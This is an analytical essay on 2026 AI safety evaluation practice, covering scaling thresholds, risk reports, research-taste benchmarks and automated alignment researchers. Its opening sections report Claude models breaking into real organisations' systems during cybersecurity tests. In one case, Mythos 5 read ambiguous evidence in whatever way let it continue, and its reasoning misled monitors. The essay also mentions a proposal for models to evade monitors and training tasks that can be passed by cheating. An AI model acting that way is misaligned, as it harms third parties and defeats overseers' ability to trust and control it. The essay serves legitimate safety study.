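Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests, and Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. The security company Irregular had built the tests, in which an AI model has to break into a made-up company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

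A written check before each run would very probably have caught the open connection. The models did not have to break out of anything, so trying to load an outside web page from each test machine should have been enough. Anthropic says only that checking every route to the internet would have helped to expose the problem sooner. But the person running the check would also have needed to know that the connection was a mistake. Irregular sometimes provides internet access on purpose to make a test realistic, and Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. An engineer who found a working connection might therefore have assumed that the other company wanted it.

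According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its staff normally check that no real business or website uses a name they have invented for a test. In one test they missed a little-known domain, and models attacked it. People register new domains all the time, so even a correct check would go out of date. Irregular now wants to repeat the check before every run.

Anthropic has since given its testing partners a list of practices. Before every evaluation, partners should confirm that the test environment is isolated and that the task has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target often starts looking elsewhere. They should also state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment, which may be wrong. Like the early boiler codes, these rules are short and checkable, and most exist because something went wrong.

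They would not have prevented a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. The testers had to predict how the model would behave to decide whether to allow access, and the available tests were little help. Anthropic says that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found in the Irregular tests. Those audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits, though they do now. The misconfigured runs also tended to go wrong hundreds of turns in, far beyond the 30 turns of a standard Petri audit.

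The incidents were harder to interpret than to detect. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing in its reasoning that the targets were simulated. For the September assessment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model's behavior did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue. They also wrote that they should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what it said.

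That lesson could go on a checklist for the next investigation, but experienced researchers already knew it in principle and still made the mistake under time pressure. Some automated monitors had the same weakness. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

Automation helped a great deal with the search for further incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed the group containing the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person would need more than 75 working years to read what Claude reviewed.

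People can still be the weak point when a machine refers cases to them. Anthropic also uses automated review to find flaws in its models' training environments, such as tasks that a model can complete only by cheating. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than staff could handle them, and the company froze changes for about a month. It found faults in more than 10% of the environments in use. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm and left the flawed environment in place.

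### Thresholds

Safety frameworks are company policies that set out in advance which AI capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do about them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that framework defined levels of capability and the protections each required, and the company committed to pause if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. Such frameworks have since influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

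The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, with two years of progress happening in one, and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if the combined effect of more computing power and better methods normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

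The threshold cannot be measured directly, because it compares the pace of progress with what it would have been without much help from AI, which nobody can observe. Someone also has to judge how much of the change is due to automation and how much to extra staff or computers. In a February 2026 entry on its policy page, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

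Once a model crosses a threshold, the recommended response is for the developer to make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. For models that might sabotage the organisation using them, the policy lists the kinds of evidence that such an argument would probably include:

- limits on what the models can access, together with code review
- tests showing that they lack the ability to carry out irreversible sabotage
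- monitoring of how they behave inside the company
- evidence that they are not inclined to deceive or sabotage

This is in effect an outline for a safety case. A developer can use it to check whether each kind of evidence is present, but it doesn't specify how good the evidence must be or how to combine it. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination" of whether an assessment is adequate.

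The policy has therefore become less mechanical over time. Anthropic says it doesn't want to bind itself to strict limits that its competitors ignore, and that it doesn't yet know in enough detail which tests or protections will matter. The second reason is plausible, because a precise rule about an unfamiliar technology can easily target the wrong thing. But flexible wording also makes it easier for a company under commercial pressure to reach the answer it wants. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should make real sacrifices before doing so. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them that year.

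### Risk reports

Anthropic now also publishes risk reports, which set out its evidence and its conclusion about how dangerous its models are. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice run, put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Under its current policy, the company issues a report every three to six months. In early 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot exercise in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside all four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the exercise.

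External reviews of these reports also follow a template. Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, list their disagreements and recommend improvements. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and METR (2026) used these headings to review part of that report. Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey about how staff used the model. METR said that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

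A careful reader with a list of common survey errors could have found most of those problems. METR also noticed that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. No heading in the template would have prompted a reviewer to look for that. METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It eventually agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

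The next report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment breaks the risk into parts and makes a numbered claim about each, so that readers can see which claims they disagree with. According to thezvi, these claims imply that the main category of risk is "very low", but Anthropic rated it "low" because it was uncertain. That adjustment was probably wise, and it required judgment, because the numbered argument doesn't determine how much to allow for the argument being wrong.

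Anthropic acknowledges that many of the claims also depend on the first one, that the models have little ability to misbehave without leaving traces. Bowkis and colleagues warned about this danger, though here Anthropic at least identified the shared assumption, so readers can examine it. Thezvi is particularly sceptical that the company would notice serious misbehaviour, since it had only recently discovered that its models had broken into real systems months before.

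This openness distinguishes the reports from the Nimrod safety case, which few people who knew the aircraft ever saw. The independence of outside reviews is less secure. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. It was a fairly light review that used only the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

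### Advice and apprenticeship

Written advice leaves the most to the reader's judgment. The AI Alignment Forum page on research taste lists eight posts, including Ethan Perez's "Tips for Empirical Alignment Research" and Paul Christiano's "My research methodology". Five have titles that present one person's practice, among them Neel Nanda's "How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety" and a researcher's journal. Personal accounts seem appropriate for a field without an agreed standard of good work, but a newcomer who reads several has to decide whose habits to copy and which of those habits contributed to the author's success.

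The advice on writing new Petri seeds shows how much a short guide can convey. It tells researchers to start with a long list of possible misbehaviours, including some that only future models might be capable of, and to draw on real incidents and conversations with colleagues. They then draft seeds, drop those that seem redundant or uninformative, and try the rest on a few models. Finally, they read the transcripts and revise any seed the auditor misunderstood. In their own revisions, the developers added specific names and places and removed language that implied nobody was watching.

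Recognising an uninformative seed is probably the hardest of these steps, because it requires predicting what researchers would learn from the result. A beginner can learn from the guide when to make that judgment, but not how to make it well. Learning that would probably require writing many seeds and discussing them with someone experienced.

Fellowships provide that kind of practice. Petri came out of two of them, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which shows that people in mentored programmes can produce work that the whole field uses. Petri is weaker evidence that mentoring creates independent researchers, because these programmes choose promising applicants, some of whom would have done well anyway, and a successful project may owe a lot to the mentor who suggested it.

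To test whether a fellowship teaches its fellows anything, researchers could compare the last applicants it accepted with the first ones it rejected, who should have been about equally promising. Some years later, reviewers who didn't know which group each person belonged to could assess the research these people had chosen and led themselves. This would be a better test than counting how many former fellows now work in AI safety, because employers may treat the fellowship as a sign of talent whether or not it taught anything. However, the rejected applicants might have found mentors elsewhere, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was, and the reviewers would need to agree on what good research looks like.

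## Tests of research judgment in people and models

Reviewers can compare researchers or models fairly only if they broadly agree on what good research looks like. In 2026, several teams measured how often experts agree when they judge safety research and arguments about AI risk, and how closely AI models' judgments match the experts'.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They started with 93 proposals that people had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. One question was how researchers could anticipate attacks that a safety test's designers never thought of. One proposal written in response was to give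 a model transcripts of its own earlier work under a monitoring system and see whether they help it get past the monitor.

Ten researchers took part, with four judging the three proposals for each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (one worthy of a full-time alignment researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, much as in established methods for eliciting expert opinion. The two pairs did not talk to each other, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's judgments against the other's.

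Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in 53% of comparisons, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed in 49%. Agreement on strong-confidence judgments rose from 59% to 68%, but each of those two figures is based on only about 60 to 70 comparisons, so the rise could easily be luck. Simply averaging the partners' original scores gave 57%, which is some reason to think that the conversations themselves helped.

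To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. These rules left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The estimate is rough because most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no second researcher had scored both, so the team drew a separate score for each proposal from researchers in the other discussion pair. A more usual comparison gives 83%, but it was possible for only 50 of the pairs.

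The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field, and not all of them were the senior people whose judgment is scarcest. They had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussion. Two researchers supplied the recorded preference for 65 of the 92 pairs, so a model could do well by learning those two people's tastes.

### What the researchers disagreed about

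Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model, Claude Fable 5, sort the 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
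| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other causes | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear text or not knowing the literature. Clearer writing and a good search tool should prevent many of these without anyone having to explain what taste is.

Disagreements about facts are harder to prevent, but experiments can settle some of them. If two researchers disagree about whether a lie detector will work on a new kind of lie, someone can test it.

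No experiment can settle how much weight novelty should get relative to importance. In one discussion, a researcher defended a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces because it was a simple first step, while her partner thought it unoriginal. They understood each other but still disagreed. A laboratory could specify how much weight each quality should get, and its staff would then agree more often, but the weights would be a policy choice and wouldn't show who was right.

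### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement between judges understates how accurate each of them is. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that two judges are equally accurate, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability *p*,

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Solving this for *p* gives *p* = ½(1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)), and the three agreement figures then imply the following.

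| Judgments | Agreement | Implied accuracy of each judge |
|---|---|---|
| Individual scores | 53% | 62% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| Final 92 pairs | 77% | 87% |

Agreement of 53%, barely above chance, doesn't show that research taste is an illusion. Two judges would agree about that often if each were independently right 62% of the time, which is much better than a coin toss.

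The calculation can also overstate the researchers' accuracy, because people who trained in the same programmes probably share some mistakes. Suppose they all prefer the wrong proposal on a fifth of the pairs. They agree perfectly on those, so to reach 77% agreement overall, they need to be right only about 83% of the time on the remaining pairs, which makes their overall accuracy 66%. Agreement of 77% is therefore consistent with accuracy of 87% or 66%, and we can't tell from the scores which is closer.

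Most of the improvement from 62% to 87% came from choosing which of the researchers' judgments to keep, so it doesn't mean that they became better judges. Four researchers comparing three proposals for each of 45 questions could produce 540 pairwise preferences, but only 19 met the requirements for confidence and score gap.

This filtering was reasonable because a test needs defensible answers, but it keeps the judgments most likely to be codifiable. Confident experts who still agree after discussion may well be applying a standard that they could explain or that a model could learn from examples. Baig and colleagues left out the close calls, where a laboratory would most want an excellent researcher's opinion. Matching the researchers on TASTE would show that a model can copy their clear verdicts, but not that it would be useful on the close calls.

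The test also contains few outstanding ideas. The researchers gave a 5 in only 20 of 1,071 ratings. Telling a weak proposal from a decent one saves a laboratory some months of wasted work, but research taste matters most for recognising the rare project that changes a field.

### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested how well 19 models could predict the recorded preference in each pair of proposals. The scores for all pairs are averages over versions that included the question the proposals were meant to answer and versions that omitted it. The other columns give results for only the versions with the question.

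| Judge | All 92 pairs | 74 pairs from different questions | 18 pairs from the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (estimate) | 77% | 76% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% |

Fable 5's 60% score on 92 pairs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points (√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92)), which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. The real interval is wider, because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

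Testing many models adds to the uncertainty. If 19 people guessed at random on 92 pairs, the luckiest would on average get about 60%, which is what Fable 5 scored. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. But the test gives little basis for ranking the models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56% and beat Opus 5, which was nine months newer and far more capable on most other tests.

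The gap between models (60%) and researchers (77%) is also less certain than it appears. Four proposals appear ten times each, and removing the pairs that contain them leaves 52 pairs. On those, the researchers agree about 70% of the time and Fable 5 scores 62%. Companies have released stronger models since August, so the 60% figure may already be out of date.

The models' poor results on proposals for the same question are easier to explain. The rubric told judges to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, because all of them answered it well enough, but the models still tended to favour the more direct answer. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on these pairs. Training had probably given the models a strong tendency to reward proposals that follow instructions, which one sentence in the rubric did not overcome.

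Fable 5's most encouraging result is its 69% on pairs from different questions, since the researchers reach only 76% on those pairs. But its score fell to 61% when the question was hidden, and the 69% could be chance, because a small test divided into several parts will often have one part with a good score.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' importance ratings correlated 0.56 to 0.83 with their own overall preferences, but only 0.07 to 0.23 with the researchers' preferences. Their novelty ratings correlated 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences and almost not at all with their own. The novelty ratings apparently captured something the researchers valued, but it had little influence on the models' choices.

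Something similar seems to happen when models review finished papers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research finding that model-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty compared with expert reviews.

This resembles Dawes's finding that people judge individual variables better than they combine them. If models share this weakness, a formula that takes a model's ratings and gives more weight to novelty might match researchers better than the model's own overall judgment does. The formula would need testing on new proposals, because one fitted to these 92 pairs would partly fit chance features of those pairs. It might also do harm, because an AI agent trained to score well on it would soon learn to make ordinary ideas sound new.

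### Adding the rubric and examples

TASTE also tests whether written criteria can transfer taste to models. The models judged the pairs in four conditions: with no guidance, with the researchers' rubric, with examples of the researchers' scores and comments on other proposals, and with both the rubric and the examples.

| Model | No guidance | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
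| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Average of all 19 models | 47% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

The rubric is about three pages long. It describes the fellowship's budget and length, defines each score, and lists the faults to forgive. For example, a judge should not penalise a proposal for choosing the wrong dataset, since the researchers can change that later, but should penalise one that merely repeats a well-known paper.

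Adding the rubric raised the average score by about five points, from slightly below chance to slightly above it, and adding examples to the rubric raised it by about three more. These gains are small, and the differences for individual models are mostly within the margin of error. But Fable 5 gained 14 points, so the best models may be able to use written criteria that weaker ones can't.

The models seem to have learned about particular people from the examples. In one explanation, a model wrote that a certain researcher usually gives a 3, marks down ideas that depend on synthetic data, and saves a 4 for security measurements on real software. It then chose the proposal that seemed closer to that researcher's habits. Baig and colleagues regard this as a flawed shortcut, so they used the rubric-only condition for their main results. But their prompt encouraged the shortcut by telling the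 model to predict one named researcher's score. When they asked models for their own judgment instead, Fable 5 still scored 60%, while some of the other models' scores rose and others fell.

These results are fairly weak evidence against codification. The researchers' individual scores agreed only 53% of the time even though they used the same rubric, so readers of such a rubric must still supply most of the judgment themselves. The study also tested only one rubric, apparently written once for human readers. Nobody checked where models misapplied it and revised it accordingly, as the MYCIN team did with its rules. Baig and colleagues also gave the models the examples only in the prompt and did not train a model on them, though a few hundred judgments from ten people would be very little training data.

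### Judging arguments

Models do much better at a related skill, reasoning about questions that experiments can't easily settle, including questions about philosophy and the risks of advanced AI. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes three tests of this skill.

The main test, LMCA, measures how well a model judges arguments, rather than whether it picks the right side of such a question. It contains 560 short texts that each defend a position, and 1,461 arguments against them. A researcher rates how good each argument is, using a detailed rubric, and the model's score depends on how closely its ratings match the researcher's. An argument can be weak even if its conclusion is true, so people with opposite views on a question can still agree about how good an argument is.

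Cooper personally rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a high score mainly shows that a model agrees with one researcher. But four to six people independently rated each argument in a validation set of about 50 of the arguments, then spent seven to eight hours in total discussing them. Cooper and colleagues report that people agreed with one another much more than they agreed with models.

The second test, ACCoRD, checks whether a model's answers are consistent. If a model gives one event a 30% chance, it shouldn't give a 40% chance to both that event and another happening. The third, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, many of them about how an agent should act when someone can predict its behaviour or when it deals with a copy of itself.

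The index runs from 0 for random guessing to 100. LMCA counts for 60% and the other two components for 20% each. Human ratings contain some noise, so even an ideal judge of arguments would score about 85 on LMCA. The highest realistic score overall is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026, Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6 (±2.1). Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that the best models will begin to approach LMCA's ceiling around August 2027. Fable 5 is already close to the ceiling on DTBench, where it answered 98% of the questions correctly.

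Opus 5 led this index in the same month that it scored 51% on TASTE. The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the difference in results. An argument is mostly written out, so a careful reader can find its weak step, whereas a research proposal's value depends on facts it doesn't contain, such as whether the method will work and what other groups have already tried. LMCA is also much larger than TASTE, and the people who built it agreed with one another more.

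Some "fuzzy" research tasks will probably become automatable before others. Criticising the argument in a safety case looks closer to being automated than choosing which project to fund. Automating that criticism would be useful, since the most dangerous mistakes in a safety case may be in how it combines its evidence. However, a critic can correctly judge every argument it reads and still not notice that an important one is missing.

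### Long tasks and useful tests

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, describes how difficult a task an AI model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first attempt each task, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. The model then gets six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%, so a model with a two-hour time horizon may itself need only a few minutes for a task that takes people two hours.

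A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's latest results appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling about every four months, or eightfold each year. METR's update adds much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and shows that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*,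 2026).

The speed of this trend is better established than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted the same month, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of ten hours might really be anything from about four to 23 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

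For safety research, the kind of task matters more than these corrections. Nearly all of METR's time-horizon tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The trend is therefore good evidence that models will soon handle very long tasks that a program can check, but it does not show how fast they are improving at tasks that people have to judge.

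The November update also tried to measure judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues say the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly, so these failures may not last.

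The evaluation-design task is unusually close to real safety work, because designing an evaluation includes choosing a proxy and the scorers build evaluations for a living. The scorers also knew what they needed, and whether a design is useful to METR is easier to judge than whether it is good research. The models failed at this task even though they can often complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours.

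METR had found the same contrast earlier in the year. In its risk report for February and March 2026, which Cooper and colleagues quote, METR concluded that AI agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts, but were exceptionally strong on problems suited to hill-climbing, where they could easily try many approaches and check each one. A safety team that can turn part of its work into such a problem may therefore get excellent help from agents, if the score it chooses measures the right thing.

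### Ideas before and after someone tries them

All these tests compare models with expert opinion. But experts who read a proposal are only predicting how the research will turn out, and they can be wrong.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) checked such predictions by having the research done. In an earlier study, reviewers had judged research ideas from a language model more novel than ideas from human experts. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out, written by either an expert or a model. Reviewers then scored the finished work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists these changes from the original scores:

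| What reviewers scored | Change for model ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall quality | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers expected the model's to be more effective than the human ones, scoring them 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher, 4.78 to 4.13, though that difference could be chance. The fall in the model's scores is a firmer result. Reviewers had judged the human ideas fairly accurately but had been far too optimistic about the model's.

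One likely reason is that language models are very good at writing text that sounds like a promising idea. Human researchers who write a fluent, specific proposal have usually thought about the problem. Reviewers who have learned to expect this will overrate a model that can write such a proposal without that thought. The ideas came from an older model and concerned language-processing research, so the gap may be larger or smaller now.

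TASTE has the same weakness, because a model wrote all its proposals and the researchers judged them before anyone had tried them. If the researchers overrated certain features, the "correct" answers reflect that mistake, and a model that avoided it would lose points.

Baig and colleagues found model-written proposals hard to judge. In December 2025 they chose the best two of 40 proposals from an earlier system and submitted them to the meeting that selects projects for the Anthropic Fellows Program, without saying that a model had written them. One came last and the other ranked 37th of 74, competing against proposals by professional researchers. Nobody noticed that either came from a model. They attribute this partly to models being able to have good ideas and partly to reviewers having too little time. Nobody can tell how much each factor contributed without carrying out the project.

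### Learning from results or citations

Models can also learn to judge research ideas from experimental results, without expert ratings. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, together with results showing which had worked better. They trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The trained model predicted the winner in 77% of new pairs, while leading models without this training did no better than chance.

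Wen and colleagues also compared their system with 25 human experts on language-processing research. The system was right 64.4% of the time and the experts 48.9%, about the same as guessing. Training a model to match any number of those experts' predictions would have taught it almost nothing about which methods work.

The 77% accuracy of Wen and colleagues' system measures how often its predictions came true, while the 77% agreement in TASTE measures how often researchers shared an opinion. The system also has a narrower task, predicting which method will score higher on a given benchmark, and a jailbreak defence can win on a benchmark that misses the attacks people use. Published papers are also a biased sample, since authors tend to publish methods that worked. The system's accuracy on unpublished ideas was 63.6%.

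Even so, predicting results would help with an important part of taste. Researchers in TASTE disagreed most often because they had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. A system with a proven record on such questions could give them a better estimate before they discussed the rest of their disagreement. Safety teams could improve the system by recording what they expected from each experiment and what they found, including for experiments that failed.

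Citations are another, much larger source of training data. Baig and colleagues mention *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) among the studies that use citation counts to measure research taste. Citations record what many researchers found worth building on, so they depend less on the opinions of a few judges and don't require paid raters.

But researchers also cite papers because they are famous, easy to extend or in a crowded field. A widely used benchmark can collect thousands of citations even if it measures the wrong thing. A safety paper that persuades researchers to abandon a dangerous approach may get few citations, because it prevents the work that might have cited it. A model trained on citations would learn what becomes influential, which is useful, but it could favour subjects that are already popular.

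### Whether to copy the experts

Matching experts' judgments is a sensible target if the aim is to save their time. Baig and colleagues point out that a model that predicts researchers' judgments well could stand in for their feedback in everyday work. A laboratory already relies on those judgments, so an equally good model would lose little accuracy on each decision and could review many more proposals. Like Dawes's formulas, the model might even outperform the researchers it learned from if their mistakes are mostly random.

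A model that copies experts' judgment would also copy the mistakes they share, so it makes sense to train and test models on experimental results wherever those can show who was right. Si and colleagues' study shows why this takes so much work. A test needs about 200 independent pairs of projects to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing. If each of the 400 projects took 100 hours, the test would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years for one person. AI agents could greatly reduce that work for projects that consist mainly of running code.

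Experiments can't settle the most important judgments, such as whether a result matters for future systems or whether a model is safe enough. Expert opinion is the only standard for these, and developers can at best check it indirectly. They could, for instance, give more weight to researchers who have predicted experimental results well. That would probably be better than weighting every opinion equally, but skill at predicting experiments may not carry over to judging importance. Kahneman and Klein found that people in most professions are skilled at some of their tasks but not others.

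Replacing many experts with one model would also remove some of the protection the field gets from their disagreements. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote will be right 94% of the time. Real researchers share some mistakes, so they gain less from voting. Five copies of one model would gain hardly anything, because they would mostly be wrong about the same proposals.

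## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

When an experiment can quickly score each idea, a laboratory can try hundreds instead of relying on someone to pick the best one in advance. Two Anthropic studies in 2026 tested how well this works for alignment research. Both used automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and interpret experiments with little human help.

### Weak teachers and strong students

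*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving such agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers can study a small version of this by having a weak model teach a strong one. The weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers train the strong model on those labels. The strong model may learn the mistakes, but it also has abilities the weak model lacks, and a good training method would bring out those abilities despite the bad labels.

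The study measured success by performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25, and one that reaches 79% has a PGR of 0.95.

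The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The student was about eight times the size of the teacher, and both were small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best PGR they reached was 0.23.

Wen and colleagues then started nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own isolated workspace and the code for the four earlier methods. Each agent thought of ideas, tested them in small experiments, trained the student and sent the student's predictions to a server, which returned the PGR. The agents posted their findings on a shared forum and could reuse one another's code. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

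The comparison with the two researchers favours the agents in several ways. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' time. They only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. Because the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, they could keep whatever happened to score best on the test data, so their score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. Even so, the agents made far more progress than these advantages seem likely to explain.

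The researchers had expected some of the agents' methods to fail and would not have thought of others. One, with a PGR of 0.75, trained the student on only half of the examples. It favoured examples whose labels agreed with those of similar examples, with similarity measured by the strong model's internal representations. If the teacher prefers one reply but rejects several that the strong model represents almost identically, the label is probably wrong. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing them would have.

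### What people had already decided

People had made most of the fuzzy decisions before the agents began. Wen and colleagues chose a question that Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success. People also invented that measure, PGR. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent measures like it only at a later stage of automation, after they can run experiments and improve scores.

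People also prepared the data. In the coding task, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at each difficulty level so that a model could not score well by guessing that solutions to hard problems were wrong. They removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces and chose a pair of models with a large gap between them.

Finally, they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions the agents soon settled on similar ideas, but still reached almost three times the researchers' score. More detailed guidance seemed to make agents do worse, whether it was a fixed sequence of steps or a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of Claude's ideas sounded principled but failed when an agent tried them, much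 like the model-written ideas in Si and colleagues' study. These last results come from development runs, which Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale.

### From small models to a production model

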